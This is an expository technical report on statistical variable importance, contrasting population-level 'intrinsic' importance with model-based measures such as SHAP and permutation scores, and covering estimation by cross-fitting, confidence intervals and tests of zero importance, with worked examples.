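# Population feature importance compared with SHAP, permutation and random-forest importance

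## Two questions about the importance of an input

Feature importance, also called variable importance, measures how much an input contributes to predicting an outcome. The inputs might be a patient's age, weight and blood pressure, and the outcome a heart attack within ten years. Statisticians have proposed many measures of importance, and these measures often rank the same inputs in the same data differently. Much of the disagreement arises because some measures describe one fitted model, while others describe the population the data came from.

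Take an outcome Y that equals X1 plus random noise. X1 and a second input, X2, both follow the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1) and have a correlation of 0.6. The noise has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of both inputs. One can think of X1 as a careful laboratory test and of X2 as a cheap test that roughly tracks it. Now suppose that an analyst who knows none of this collects twenty cases, runs a linear regression and gets the formula

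prediction = 0.7 × X1 + 0.3 × X2

With so few cases this is an unremarkable result, since the coefficient on X2 has a standard error of about 0.3.

One question is how much this formula uses X2. It uses X2 a fair amount, since raising X2 by one unit while holding X1 fixed raises the prediction by 0.3. The other question is how much worse anyone would predict Y if X2 were unavailable. They would do no worse, because X2 carries information about Y only by tracking X1, and anyone who has X1 already has that information. X2 is a proxy, an input that correlates with a useful input but adds nothing to it. A proxy can still be worth having when the useful input is missing. If nobody had measured X1, the prediction 0.6 × X2 would account for 18 percent of the variation in Y.

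Model-based importance is how much one fitted model or learning procedure relies on an input. Intrinsic importance is how much predictive power the best possible predictor would lose without the input. Zhao and Williamson (2026), in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance*, call model-based measures "extrinsic" and count among them regression coefficients, the impurity and permutation scores of random forests, and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs. They treat both kinds as worth studying, and an analyst may well want both.

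### Predictors, losses and the conditional mean

A prediction function is any rule that turns input values into a prediction. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) call such a function a "model" and use "algorithm" for the procedure that takes in a data set and returns a model. Linear regression is an algorithm in this sense. The formula with 0.7 and 0.3 is the model it returned for twenty particular cases, and another twenty would have given different coefficients.

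Comparing prediction functions requires a loss, which is a penalty for each wrong prediction. The usual choice for numerical outcomes is the squared error, (Y − prediction)², and its average over the population is the mean squared error. R-squared puts this error on a scale that is easier to read. It is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of Y, so always predicting the average of Y scores 0 and perfect prediction scores 1. In the example, Y has variance 2, one unit from X1 and one from the noise. Using X1 as the prediction leaves only the noise as error, so the mean squared error is 1 and R-squared is 0.5. The analyst's formula has a mean squared error of 1.072 and an R-squared of 0.464.

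No function of X1 and X2 can beat 0.5, and the reason is general. Write μ(X) for the conditional mean, the average of Y among all members of the population who share the input values X. For any prediction function f,

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[(Y − μ(X))²] + E[(μ(X) − f(X))²]

where E stands for the average over the population. To get there, split Y − f(X) into (Y − μ(X)) + (μ(X) − f(X)) and square the sum. The cross term vanishes: among cases with the same inputs, μ(X) − f(X) is a constant, while Y − μ(X) averages to zero. On the right-hand side, the choice of f has no influence on the first term, and the second is never negative and reaches zero when f equals μ. So under squared error the conditional mean is the best predictor. In the example the conditional mean is simply X1, and the analyst's 1.072 splits into 1 for the noise and 0.072 for the distance between the fitted formula and X1. Zhao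 and Williamson rely on this identity to work out how far an importance score from fitted models can stray from the intrinsic one.

A different loss can have a different best predictor; under absolute error, it is the conditional median. But the conditional mean, or a rule based on it, is still best under most of the common scores. For a yes-or-no outcome coded 1 and 0, the conditional mean is the probability of a yes. Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *A general framework for inference on algorithm-agnostic variable importance*, show that predicting yes wherever that probability exceeds one half gives the highest classification accuracy, and that the probability itself maximises the AUC, the chance that a randomly drawn positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly drawn negative one. This is convenient because most machine-learning methods for prediction already try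 to estimate the conditional mean.

A model or learner is misspecified when its form cannot express anything close to the best predictor. If Y = X² and X is standard normal, for example, the best straight line is flat, so a linear model gives no weight to X even though X determines Y completely.

The analyst's formula has a different defect: it was fitted to too few cases. A linear formula can express X1 exactly, and with more data the coefficients would settle at 1 and 0. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) uses "model error" for the whole gap between an input's importance in the population and the importance that the fitted models induce. The term covers error from small training samples as well as from misspecification. More cases will correct the analyst's formula, but they will not make a straight line fit a parabola.

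### Two meanings of "model-agnostic"

The literature calls both kinds of importance "model-agnostic", but in different senses. In one sense, the term describes a method that works with any fitted model, whatever its internal structure. Permutation importance, which shuffles an input's values and records how much the error grows, fits this description because it needs only a model's predictions on the inputs it is given. The same is true of SHAP in its general form. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use the term in this sense when they restrict their comparison to model-agnostic estimators, so they leave out scores that exist only for trees, such as split gain and Gini importance.

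When Williamson and colleagues call importance a "model-agnostic population parameter", they mean that it has a value before anyone has fitted a model, just as the average height of a country's adults has a value before anyone has taken a sample. For X2 in the example, that value is zero. Permutation importance is model-agnostic in a different sense, because it can be applied to any fitted model, but it gives X2 a positive score in the formula with 0.3 and a score of zero in the formula that consists of X1 alone. From here on, "model-agnostic" means only that a method applies to any fitted model, and "intrinsic" describes a quantity whose definition involves no fitted model.

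### From R-squared differences to a population quantity

The oldest version of the intrinsic idea comes from linear regression. The analyst fits one regression with all inputs and another without the input in question, and takes the difference between the two R-squared values. If the linear model is correct, the distinction between model and population hardly matters, because with enough data the regression converges to the best predictor. If the model is misspecified, the difference describes only the best linear fit, which may have little to do with what the input could contribute. *Nonparametric variable importance assessment using machine learning techniques* (Williamson, Gilbert and colleagues, 2017) traces extensions of R-squared that don't assume linearity back to work by Doksum and Samarov in 1995, though that work considered only one family of estimators, kernel smoothers.

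Machine learning brought better predictors, along with importance scores tied to particular algorithms. In 2001, Breiman's *Random Forests* introduced permutation importance for the random forest, which averages many decision trees grown on random variations of the data. The paper also includes a case where permutation importance differs from intrinsic importance. On a diabetes data set, variable 2 had by far the highest permutation score, followed by variables 8 and 6. A forest that used only variable 2 had an error rate of 29.7 percent, compared with 23.1 percent with all the variables. Adding variable 8 reduced the error only to 29.4 percent, while adding the lower-ranked variable 6 instead reduced it to 26.4 percent. Breiman explained this with the example of two identical inputs. The forest picks each about equally often, so scrambling either one raises the error equally, but a predictor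 that already has one gains nothing from the other. Variable 8 carried some of the same information as variable 2, much as X2 does with X1.

The same year, in a reply to critics of *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, Breiman (2001) admitted to having puzzled over what makes a variable important. Breiman proposed that a variable is important if deleting it seriously harms predictive accuracy, but noted that deleting either of two highly correlated variables hardly changes accuracy, while deleting both may make it fall sharply. Breiman considered it an advantage of the random-forest score that it identifies both variables, and concluded that importance "does not yet have a satisfactory theoretical definition". Intrinsic importance has the same problem, since two identical copies of a useful input each have an intrinsic importance of zero. Their joint value appears only when one considers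 them as a group or shares the credit between them.

van der Laan (2006), in *Statistical Inference for Variable Importance*, reversed the usual order of work. Analysts had been learning a predictor first and then reading importance off the fit. van der Laan proposed to start by defining importance as a parameter, a single number that belongs to the population, and only then to look for the best way of estimating it, with a confidence interval. The parameter of 2006 was not yet lost predictive power. It was a difference in average outcomes: how much the expected value of Y changes between an input value of a and an input value of 0, with the other inputs left as they are. In the running example this difference is a for X1 and zero for X2. Its drawback for general prediction problems is that somebody has to choose a meaningful a, which is easy for a drug that patients either take or do not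 take and awkward for blood pressure.

Scores taken from a fitted model have continued to draw criticism. *Variable Importance and Prediction Methods for Longitudinal Problems with Missing Variables* argues that coefficients from the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, rest on a model that is probably wrong. It also argues that the random-forest score represents no statistical or causal parameter. This second objection is too strong, because Fisher and colleagues define permutation importance for a fixed model as a ratio of two population averages, the model's expected loss with the input scrambled divided by its expected loss with the input unscrambled. That ratio is a valid parameter, and the objection holds only in that each fitted model has its own value of it.

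*Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016; journal version 2018) introduced LOCO, short for leave one covariate out, as a way to assess an input when one regards the working model as incorrect. The method fits the model, refits it without the input, and compares the errors of the two fits on fresh cases. The name now covers two quantities. In the original paper the inference is about two particular fitted functions, so Zhao and Williamson classify LOCO as extrinsic importance. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) instead defines the "LOCO parameter" with the true conditional means in place of the fitted functions. This makes it a property of the population and, up to scaling, a difference in R-squared that doesn't assume a linear model.

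The 2017 working paper by Williamson and colleagues had defined importance as the same difference in R-squared and given an estimator with a confidence interval. Inputs with zero importance, such as X2, were hard to test with that method. The general framework, published as a preprint in 2020 and in a journal in 2023, added a valid test for them. It also allowed any suitable measure of predictive power in place of R-squared, so the same definition works for accuracy or AUC.

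### Who needs which answer

An auditor of a deployed model needs model-based importance. For example, some American courts use risk scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and one concern is that the scores may draw on race or sex. Intrinsic importance cannot settle that concern, because a score might use race even if race adds nothing to the best possible prediction of reoffending, just as the analyst's formula uses X2.

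Fisher and colleagues studied such a score, the proprietary COMPAS, whose formula they could not inspect. They took a broad class of models that predict the COMPAS score from criminal records in Broward County, Florida, kept those that predicted it nearly as well as a benchmark, and computed the smallest and largest reliance on race and sex among them. They concluded that race, sex and their likely proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion holds only if at least one of the models they kept relies on these inputs as much as COMPAS does. They had to work with a range because models of almost equal accuracy can use quite different inputs, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The analyst's formula and the formula X1 are a mild example, since their R-squared values are 0.464 and 0.5 but they use X2 very differently.

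A refused loan applicant is in the auditor's position. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that such a person wants to know why this bank's model rejected the application and what would change its output, so an explanation has to credit the inputs the model uses. They contrast the applicant with a biologist looking for genes that determine how a leukaemia responds to drugs. The biologist does not care about the particular regression, since many others would have fitted equally well. Even so, the biologist may not want plain intrinsic importance, which gives a pure proxy no credit. Chen and colleagues prefer to spread credit over correlated genes that are all informative, because the ranking is used to pick candidates for further testing.

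Intrinsic importance applies most directly to decisions about what to measure. In *Inference on summaries of a model-agnostic longitudinal variable importance trajectory*, Williamson, Moodie and colleagues (2026) point to measurements that cost money or hurt the patient, such as an endoscopic ultrasound. If the best predictor does about as well without the measurement, a clinician has a reason to skip it. They study a questionnaire item on suicidal thoughts, used to predict suicide attempts after a mental health visit.

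*Inference for model-agnostic longitudinal variable importance* (Williamson, 2023) presented an earlier analysis of that item, based on the records of 184,782 people. The item's importance, averaged over six measurement times, was 0.132 when the predictor used no other inputs. It fell to 0.040 when the predictor already included age and sex, and to 0.033 (95 percent confidence interval 0.010 to 0.056) when it also included any recorded history of self-harm. Each figure applies to a different practical question, because an input's importance depends on which other inputs are available. For a clinic that already records age, sex and self-harm, the relevant figure is 0.033.

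Applied researchers have begun to report both kinds of importance. *Inclusion of a multi-ancestry polygenic risk score*, a study of weight gain, lists each input's SHAP score next to the change in AUC when the model runs without that input. Removing age at the start lowered AUC by about 0.06, and removing a genetic risk score, the second most important input by this measure, lowered it by 0.02. The drop in AUC is the figure to weigh against the cost of genotyping a patient, while the SHAP score describes how strongly the predictions of a fitted model that includes the genetic score respond to it.

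## Importance as lost predictive power

To turn intrinsic importance into a formula, Williamson and colleagues need a way to score predictors and a class of candidates to choose from.

Write P for the population and V(f, P) for the predictive power of a prediction function f in that population, with larger values for better predictions. Let F be the class of candidate functions. The best predictor, f₀, is the function in F with the highest V, and V(f₀, P) is the most predictive power that anyone can get out of the inputs. Next, choose the inputs to assess and call this set s. It may contain one input or several. Some functions in F ignore s, which means that their predictions stay the same when the inputs in s change and the others do not. These functions form a smaller class, Fₛ, and the best of them is f₀,ₛ. The intrinsic importance of s is

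ψₛ = V(f₀, P) − V(f₀,ₛ, P)

This difference cannot be negative because every function in Fₛ also belongs to F, so the best function in F scores at least as well as the best function in Fₛ. How large ψ must be before an input deserves attention depends on the application.

The class F has to be rich. If it held only straight lines, ψ would again be the difference between two linear R-squared values, and the importance of X in the earlier example Y = X² would be 0 instead of 1. Williamson and colleagues therefore leave F unrestricted apart from technical conditions, so ψ does not depend on the choice of F. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) use the same idea in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*. They call it "universal predictive power" and contrast it with the predictive power that one trained model draws from the inputs.

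### Four measures of predictive power

Williamson and colleagues work out four choices of V. R-squared works for any numerical outcome, while the other three require a yes-or-no outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. The last column of the table applies each measure to an example in which the only input, X, is a fair coin flip. Y is 1 with probability 0.6 after tails and 0.9 after heads.

| Measure | V(f, P) | Best predictor | Importance of the coin |
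|---|---|---|---|
| R-squared | 1 − E[(Y − f(X))²] / Var(Y) | μ(X) | 0.12 |
| Deviance | 1 − E[Y log f(X) + (1 − Y) log(1 − f(X))] / [π log π + (1 − π) log(1 − π)] | μ(X) | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | probability that f(X) = Y | yes where μ(X) > 1/2 | 0 |
| AUC | probability that f(X) < f(X′), given Y = 0 and Y′ = 1 | μ(X) | 0.20 |

As before, μ(X) is the conditional mean of Y. The overall share of yes outcomes is π, and (X, Y) and (X′, Y′) are two independent draws from the population. Ties count as half in the AUC. The deviance measure compares the log-probability that f assigns to the actual outcomes with the log-probability from predicting π for everyone.

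Among cases with the same input values x, a prediction of yes is right with probability μ(x) and a prediction of no with probability 1 − μ(x), so the most accurate predictor picks the more likely answer for each x. For the AUC, f can be treated as a medical test that flags everyone who scores above some cut-off. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on optimal tests, implies that for any fixed false-positive rate (the share of healthy people flagged by mistake), the test detects the most sick people if it ranks patients by μ/(1 − μ), which is the same ranking as by μ. Since this ranking is best at every false-positive rate, it also gives the largest area under the curve.

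Without the inputs in s, the conditional mean given the remaining inputs replaces μ. In the coin example no inputs remain, so the best predictor predicts 0.75 for everyone. Predictive performance is then worse under three of the measures, but accuracy is unchanged because yes is the more likely outcome after both heads and tails, so the best guess is always yes.

### Equivalent forms under squared error

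For one input Xⱼ, write X₋ⱼ for all the other inputs and μ₋ⱼ for the conditional mean of Y given those others. The squared-error identity from the previous section splits the error of any function f into the error of μ plus the average squared distance between f and μ. Putting μ₋ⱼ in the place of f gives

E[(Y − μ₋ⱼ)²] − E[(Y − μ)²] = E[(μ − μ₋ⱼ)²]

The left side is the increase in mean squared error from losing Xⱼ, which equals the drop in R-squared times Var(Y). The right side is the average squared gap between the two best predictors, and Y no longer appears in it. A third form follows because μ₋ⱼ is itself an average of μ, taken over all cases that share the same values of the other inputs. Within such a group, the average of (μ − μ₋ⱼ)² is simply the variance of μ. Hence

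E[(μ − μ₋ⱼ)²] = E[Var(μ(X) | X₋ⱼ)]

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, list all of these forms and note that the last one is called the total or upper Sobol index in sensitivity analysis, the study of how a computer simulation's output responds to its inputs. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, add a form that belongs with permutation importance, in which Xⱼ is redrawn to match the other inputs. They object to the common practice of grouping importance methods by whether they refit a model, average over an input or perturb it, since methods from all three groups can estimate this same number. Their point holds for the best predictor, but the forms can give different answers for a fitted model that falls short of it.

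One formula in their paper needs correcting. Their theorem opens with E[Var(Y | X₋ⱼ)], the average variance of the outcome given the other inputs, as the definition of the index. But this quantity splits into two parts:

E[Var(Y | X₋ⱼ)] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[Var(μ(X) | X₋ⱼ)]

The first part is noise that remains even with every input available, and only the second is importance. In the running example, the printed formula would give the proxy X2 the noise variance, 1, instead of 0. The proof ends with the correct expression, so only the stated formula is wrong. The printed and correct formulas agree for a simulation without noise. *Efficient SAGE Estimation via Causal Structure Learning* (2023) avoids the problem by subtracting the variance of Y with the input from its variance without the input, which cancels the noise.

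In the running example, the best predictor with both inputs is X1. Without X1, the best predictor is 0.6 × X2, and the average squared gap between the two predictors is E[(X1 − 0.6 × X2)²] = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Dividing by Var(Y) = 2 gives 0.32 on the R-squared scale, which matches the drop from 0.5 to 0.18. Without X2, the best predictor is still X1, so X2 has an importance of 0 on either scale.

More generally, if μ is linear and Xⱼ has coefficient βⱼ, Verdinelli and Wasserman show that the importance in squared-error units is

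βⱼ² × E[(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ])²]

The second factor is the part of the variation in Xⱼ that the other inputs cannot predict. Verdinelli and Wasserman call βⱼ² alone the "intrinsic importance", but this report always uses the term for the whole product, because only the product measures lost predictive power.

### Cross-entropy and information

A predictor may also give a whole probability distribution for Y instead of a single number. Cross-entropy scores it by the average negative log-probability (or log-density) it assigned to the actual outcome. The best predictor is the true distribution of Y given the inputs. Covert and colleagues show that its predictive power, measured against the best prediction without inputs, equals the mutual information between the inputs and Y. Removing Xⱼ lowers this power by the conditional mutual information I(Y; Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ), which is how much Xⱼ reduces uncertainty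 about Y once the other inputs are known.

If the noise in the running example is normal with variance 1, the variance of Y is 1.64 given X2 and 1 given both inputs. The conditional mutual information is then half the natural logarithm of 1.64, or about 0.25, for X1 and 0 for X2. The deviance measure in the table is the conditional mutual information for a yes-or-no outcome, divided by the total uncertainty about Y.

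### Copies, interactions and groups

In the running example, the importance of X1 is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between X1 and X2. It falls from 1 when the inputs are uncorrelated to 0.64 at a correlation of 0.6 and 0.19 at 0.9. At a correlation of 1, the inputs are copies of each other, and both have an importance of 0 even though either one alone explains half the variance of Y.

Verdinelli and Wasserman call this decline "correlation distortion". They accept that zero is technically correct for a copy, since dropping it loses no predictive power, but they worry that a user will conclude that μ does not depend on X1. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that whether this is a problem depends on the purpose. In predicting house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area overlap, and an analyst who wants to know what each one contributes uniquely should give both less importance.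 Their view fits the definition better, because how much predictive power disappears with an input depends on its overlap with the others. An analyst who wants to know how steeply the predictions respond to X1 should look at a different quantity.

Interactions have the reverse effect. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, consider two fair coins, X1 and X2, with Y equal to 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The two coins together determine Y, but neither gives any information about it alone. Removing either coin reduces R-squared from 1 to 0, so each has an importance of 1, and the importances add up to twice the total R-squared. In the running example, they add up to 0.32, which is 0.18 less than the total of 0.5, because either input can supply that 0.18 when the other is removed. Intrinsic importances are therefore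 not shares of a total, so a pie chart of them would be misleading.

The definition also applies to a group of inputs, with s containing every member of the group. A group is at least as important as any smaller group inside it, because removing more inputs leaves fewer functions to choose from. In the running example, X1 and X2 together have an R-squared importance of 0.5, as does a group of two exact copies of X1.

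Williamson and colleagues illustrate the use of groups with a simulation. The outcome is 1 whenever 2.5 × X1 + 3.5 × X2 plus standard normal noise is positive, and no other input affects it. If all inputs are independent, the best possible accuracy is about 0.93 with X1 and 0.79 without it, which gives X1 an importance of 0.136. If a third input, X3, has a correlation of 0.7 with X1, the importance of X1 falls to 0.081, because X3 recovers part of the accuracy lost by removing X1. The importance of X1 and X3 as a group is still 0.136. An analyst who suspects such an overlap can learn more from the group's importance than from the separate values, but has to know or guess which inputs to group.

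### When zero importance means conditional independence

An input Xⱼ is conditionally independent of Y if it carries no information about Y among cases that share the same values of the other inputs. The proxy X2 in the running example is one such input. The distribution of Y given all inputs is then the same as its distribution given the others, so removing Xⱼ doesn't change a best predictor that depends only on this distribution. Xⱼ therefore always has zero importance under the measures discussed so far.

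The converse can fail, depending on V. Suppose Y is normal with mean X1 and variance X2, where X2 is independent of X1 and equals 1 or 9 with equal probability. Ewald and colleagues use a similar example, but they draw X2 from a standard normal distribution, which would make some of the variances negative. Under squared error, the best prediction is the conditional mean, X1, so X2 has no importance. But a forecaster who wants a range that contains Y 95 percent of the time needs about X1 ± 2 when X2 is 1 and about X1 ± 6 when X2 is 9.

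Under cross-entropy, X2 does have positive importance, because the prediction is a whole distribution. Importance is then the conditional mutual information, which is zero exactly when Xⱼ and Y are conditionally independent. Under squared error, zero importance is also equivalent to conditional independence if the mean determines the rest of the distribution. This is true for a yes-or-no outcome, where the mean is the probability of a yes, and when Y equals μ(X) plus noise that is independent of all inputs, as in the running example.

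Reyero Lobo and colleagues want every importance measure to give an input zero if and only if the input is conditionally independent of Y. This "minimal axiom", as they call it, would let analysts judge importance with the many existing tests of conditional independence. For squared error to satisfy it, they assume independent noise, and they argue that this is a small restriction because machine-learning models generally capture only the mean. That argument is fair for models trained to predict a mean, but it does not cover models that predict quantiles or whole distributions, for which the variance example matters.

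They also count accuracy among the measures that satisfy the axiom, but the coin from the table is a counterexample. The coin changes the probability of a yes from 0.6 to 0.9, so it is not independent of Y. But the probability stays above one half, so the coin's accuracy importance is 0. A hospital that used accuracy to decide which measurements to keep could discard one that separates moderate from very high risk.

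Even where zero importance means conditional independence, an analyst cannot always drop every input with zero importance at once. If a useful input appears twice, each copy has zero importance, but dropping both can lose information about Y. Reyero Lobo and colleagues exclude copies by assuming that no input is an exact function of the others, but this assumption is too weak to rule out the problem. Suppose that X1 and X2 always have the same sign, that their sizes are unrelated, and that Y depends only on the sign. Neither input is a function of the other, and each has zero importance because the other supplies the sign, yet dropping both makes Y entirely unpredictable. The safe procedure is to assess inputs as a group before dropping them together.

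### What the value depends on

ψ depends on the other available inputs, the population and V, but not on a fitted model.

Ewald and colleagues describe a doctor working with several biomarkers who may want to know whether a marker is associated with a disease at all, whether the best prediction requires it, or whether a particular set of other markers could replace it. Answering the first question means assessing the marker on its own, the second means assessing it alongside all the other markers, and the third means assessing it alongside only the chosen set.

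The choice of other inputs appeared to affect importance in an analysis of HIV by Williamson and colleagues. They used 611 laboratory viruses made from patients' samples to predict whether an antibody called VRC01 neutralises a virus, and sorted features of the virus's envelope protein into 13 groups. When the only other input was the patient's geographic region, at least five groups had clearly significant AUC importance. When the other inputs included all the remaining features, only the group of positions where the antibody binds did. The two analyses also defined the outcome differently, which may explain part of the difference.

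Importance also depends on the population. If a second clinic sees a narrower range of patients, X1 and X2 might have a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1, while Y is still X1 plus the same noise and the correlation between X1 and X2 is still 0.6. The importance of X1 then falls from 0.64 to 0.16 in squared-error units, and from 0.32 to 0.13 on the R-squared scale. The relation between X1 and Y is the same in both clinics, but patients in the second vary less in X1, which leaves less variation in Y for it to predict. Applying an importance value from one population to another therefore requires new evidence.

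Reversibly recoding an input does not change ψ. For example, we can replace a gene count by its logarithm without affecting ψ, because a predictor can undo the logarithm. But recoding the outcome can change how the inputs rank, because under squared error, predicting income and predicting its logarithm are different problems.

### Predictive and causal importance

Verdinelli and Wasserman distinguish an input's intrinsic importance, meaning its importance in a population, from its causal importance, which concerns what would have happened if the input had been different. For example, they ask how the outcome would have differed if Mary had been five years younger. Intrinsic importance cannot answer such questions in general, because it depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and outcome, and different causal mechanisms can produce the same joint distribution.

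The two-coin data could come from different mechanisms. In one, someone tosses X1 and X2 and sets Y to 1 if they differ, so turning over X1 changes Y. In another, which Reyero Lobo and colleagues use to make a different point, someone tosses X1 and Y and sets X2 to 1 if they differ, so turning over X1 changes X2 but not Y. Both mechanisms produce the same four combinations of values, each with probability one quarter, so no amount of data on these variables can distinguish them. X1 has an R-squared importance of 1 in both, but it affects Y only in the first.

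A real cause can also have zero importance. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, and the inputs include blood pressure after treatment, then knowing who took the drug adds nothing to the prediction.

Under stronger assumptions, permutation importance is linked to causal effects. Khan, Saarela and Kustra (2025), in *Marginal and Conditional Importance Measures from Machine Learning Models*, show that population versions of permutation importance that use the true conditional mean amount to averages of squared treatment effects. Their result extends earlier work by Fisher and colleagues from treatments with two levels to treatments with several levels or a continuous dose. It requires that, among people with the same values of the other inputs, who receives which treatment is unrelated to how they would fare under each one. Every treatment level must also have a positive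 probability, whatever the values of those inputs.

For a treatment that people either take or do not take, the variance form of ψ leads to a similar formula. Let Z be the other inputs, e(Z) the share of people with those values who take the treatment, and τ(Z) the average effect of the treatment among them. Given Z, the conditional mean takes two values that lie τ(Z) apart, so under the two conditions the importance in squared-error units is

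E[e(Z) × (1 − e(Z)) × τ(Z)²]

Squaring the effect removes its direction but keeps opposite effects from canceling. A treatment that adds 2 to the outcome for half of the people and subtracts 2 for the other half has an average effect of zero. If Z identifies the two halves and a random half of each takes the treatment, its importance is 0.25 × 4 = 1. Importance can also differ greatly from the strength of an effect. If only a random 1% of each half takes the treatment, its importance is about 0.04, although its effect on each person who takes it is just as large.

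Williamson and colleagues also allow V to be causal. In one extension, f is a rule that decides from a patient's inputs whether to treat, and V is the average outcome if doctors followed that rule for every patient. The best rule treats a patient when treatment improves the expected outcome, and ψ is how much worse the average outcome becomes when doctors decide without a given input. Estimating this V requires assumptions much like those of Khan and colleagues. Even then, ψ measures the input's value for choosing treatments, not the effect of changing the input. If age shifts the expected outcome by the same amount with and without treatment, and is unrelated to the other inputs, it has no importance under this V, however well it predicts Y.

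## Estimating and testing intrinsic importance

The two best predictors in the definition of intrinsic importance are unknown, so an analyst has to learn them from data. Williamson and colleagues fit one function with all the inputs and another without the inputs in s, then calculate the difference in their predictive power. This is a plug-in estimator because it substitutes the fitted functions for f₀ and f₀,ₛ in the formula for ψ. Different learners give different estimates of the same ψ.

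The learner should be flexible, because a misspecified one can converge to the wrong importance value however large the sample. Williamson and colleagues mostly use the Super Learner, which fits several methods, such as random forests and the lasso, and uses cross-validation to choose the best-performing weighted average of their predictions.

### The cross-fitted estimator

A flexible learner predicts its own training cases too well, and this error does not cancel when its performance without an input is subtracted from its performance with it. An extreme example is a learner that predicts each case by copying the outcome of the most similar training case. On the training data, the most similar case is the case itself, so the learner is right every time, with or without the input, and every input appears to have zero importance.

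Cross-fitting avoids this by always scoring a function on cases that the learner has not seen:

1. Divide the cases at random into K parts of roughly equal size, for example five.
2. Set one part aside. On the remaining parts, fit the learner once with all inputs and once without the inputs in s.
3. Compute the predictive power of both fitted functions on the part set aside. Subtract the score without s from the score with all inputs.
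4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each of the other parts.
5. Average the K differences to get the estimate of ψ.
6. Estimate the standard error from the held-out cases. For a 95 percent confidence interval, go 1.96 standard errors up and down from the estimate.

Each case helps to fit some of the functions and to score others, so no data go to waste.

### Why small fitting errors do little harm

Flexible learners usually approach the best predictor more slowly than a sample average approaches its population value. In many statistical problems, this slower convergence biases plug-in estimates, so the analyst has to correct them. Williamson and colleagues show that estimates of intrinsic importance need no correction under R-squared, deviance, accuracy or AUC, because the best predictor maximizes V.

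Near the top of a hill the ground is almost flat, so a small step away costs little height. In the same way, the derivative of V is zero at f₀ in every direction, and what remains is a squared term:

V(f₀, P) − V(f, P) ≤ C × ‖f − f₀‖²

Here ‖f − f₀‖ is the distance between the two functions and C is a constant. For R-squared, the two sides are equal if C is 1/Var(Y) and the squared distance is the average squared difference between the functions. In the running example, the formula 0.7 × X1 + 0.3 × X2 misses each correct coefficient by 0.3, which lowers R-squared by 0.036. Halving both errors gives 0.85 × X1 + 0.15 × X2, which lowers R-squared by 0.009, a quarter as much.

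The estimate also has a sampling error, which shrinks like n^(-1/2), where n is the number of cases. The squared distance must shrink faster than that to become negligible relative to the sampling error, so the distance itself must shrink faster than n^(-1/4). With 10,000 cases, n^(-1/4) is 0.1 and n^(-1/2) is 0.01. A correctly specified regression meets the condition easily, since its error shrinks like n^(-1/2). Whether a flexible learner meets it depends on how complicated the best predictor is, which the analyst does not know.

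Accuracy needs one more condition, because a tiny error in a probability can flip a prediction from yes to no. If the fitted probabilities are off by at most t, only cases with a true probability within t of one half can flip, and each flip lowers expected accuracy by at most 2t. Williamson and colleagues assume that the share of such cases is at most proportional to t. The total loss in accuracy is then at most proportional to t², again a squared term.

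This protection applies to the difference in predictive power, but not to every formula that equals it in the population. Reyero Lobo and colleagues point out that the average squared gap between the two predictors needs a correction when an analyst estimates it directly. Suppose a learner shrinks both best predictors in the running example by 10 percent, to 0.9 × X1 and 0.54 × X2. The difference in mean squared error is then 0.634, close to the true importance of 0.64, while the average squared gap is 0.518.

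### The influence function and the confidence interval

An influence function describes how much each case moves an estimate. When the fitting errors are negligible, the estimate minus the true ψ is approximately the average of the influence function over the sample. Like a sample mean, the estimate is then approximately normal, and its standard error is the standard deviation of the influence function divided by √n.

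For the importance of Xⱼ in squared-error units, the influence function is

(Y − μ₋ⱼ)² − (Y − μ)² − ψ

The first two terms give the increase in squared error for one case when the predictor loses Xⱼ. For X1 in the running example, with normal noise, this increase has a mean of 0.64 and a standard deviation of 1.84. With 1,000 cases the standard error is 0.058, so a typical interval is 0.64 ± 0.11. Williamson and colleagues also prove that the estimator is efficient. This means roughly that no well-behaved alternative has a smaller variance in large samples unless it assumes more about the population.

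### What goes wrong at zero

This argument fails for the proxy X2. The best predictor is X1 whether or not X2 is available, so leaving out X2 doesn't change the squared error for any case. The influence function is therefore also zero, and only the fitting errors remain.

In linear regression, fitting a coefficient for X2 from n cases raises the mean squared error on new cases by about 1/n, so the estimated importance of X2 is about −1/n on average. Its random variation over n held-out cases is also of order 1/n, so collecting more data doesn't shrink the bias relative to the noise. Flexible learners usually have larger and less predictable fitting errors. Williamson and colleagues warn that a test may then reject a true hypothesis of zero importance too often, or almost never, depending on the learner.

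Their remedy is sample splitting, which scores the function with all inputs on one half of the cases and the function without s on the other half. Because the halves do not overlap, the sampling errors of the two scores no longer cancel, and the difference between the scores has a positive variance even when ψ is zero. An ordinary z-test therefore works unless all the inputs together have no predictive power in the population.

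Evaluating the two predictors on separate halves of the data makes the test much weaker, because the noise no longer cancels. Suppose a third input, independent of X1 and X2, has an importance of 0.05 in squared-error units, and the analyst has 1,000 cases. If the analyst evaluates both predictors on the same cases, a noisy case raises both errors, and most of the noise drops out of the difference. The standard error is then 0.014, so the expected estimate is 3.5 standard errors above zero. With separate halves, the standard error is 0.092, and a one-sided test at the 5 percent level detects the input only about 14 percent of the time. These figures assume normal variables and ignore fitting error.

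Cross-fitting scores each function on cases that were not used to fit it, which prevents overfitting from distorting the scores. Sample splitting uses different cases to score the function with all inputs and the function without s, which makes a test of zero importance valid. Williamson and colleagues combine the two methods by cutting the data into 2K parts. They score functions with all inputs on the odd-numbered parts and functions without s on the even-numbered parts, fitting each function on all the parts except the one used to score it.

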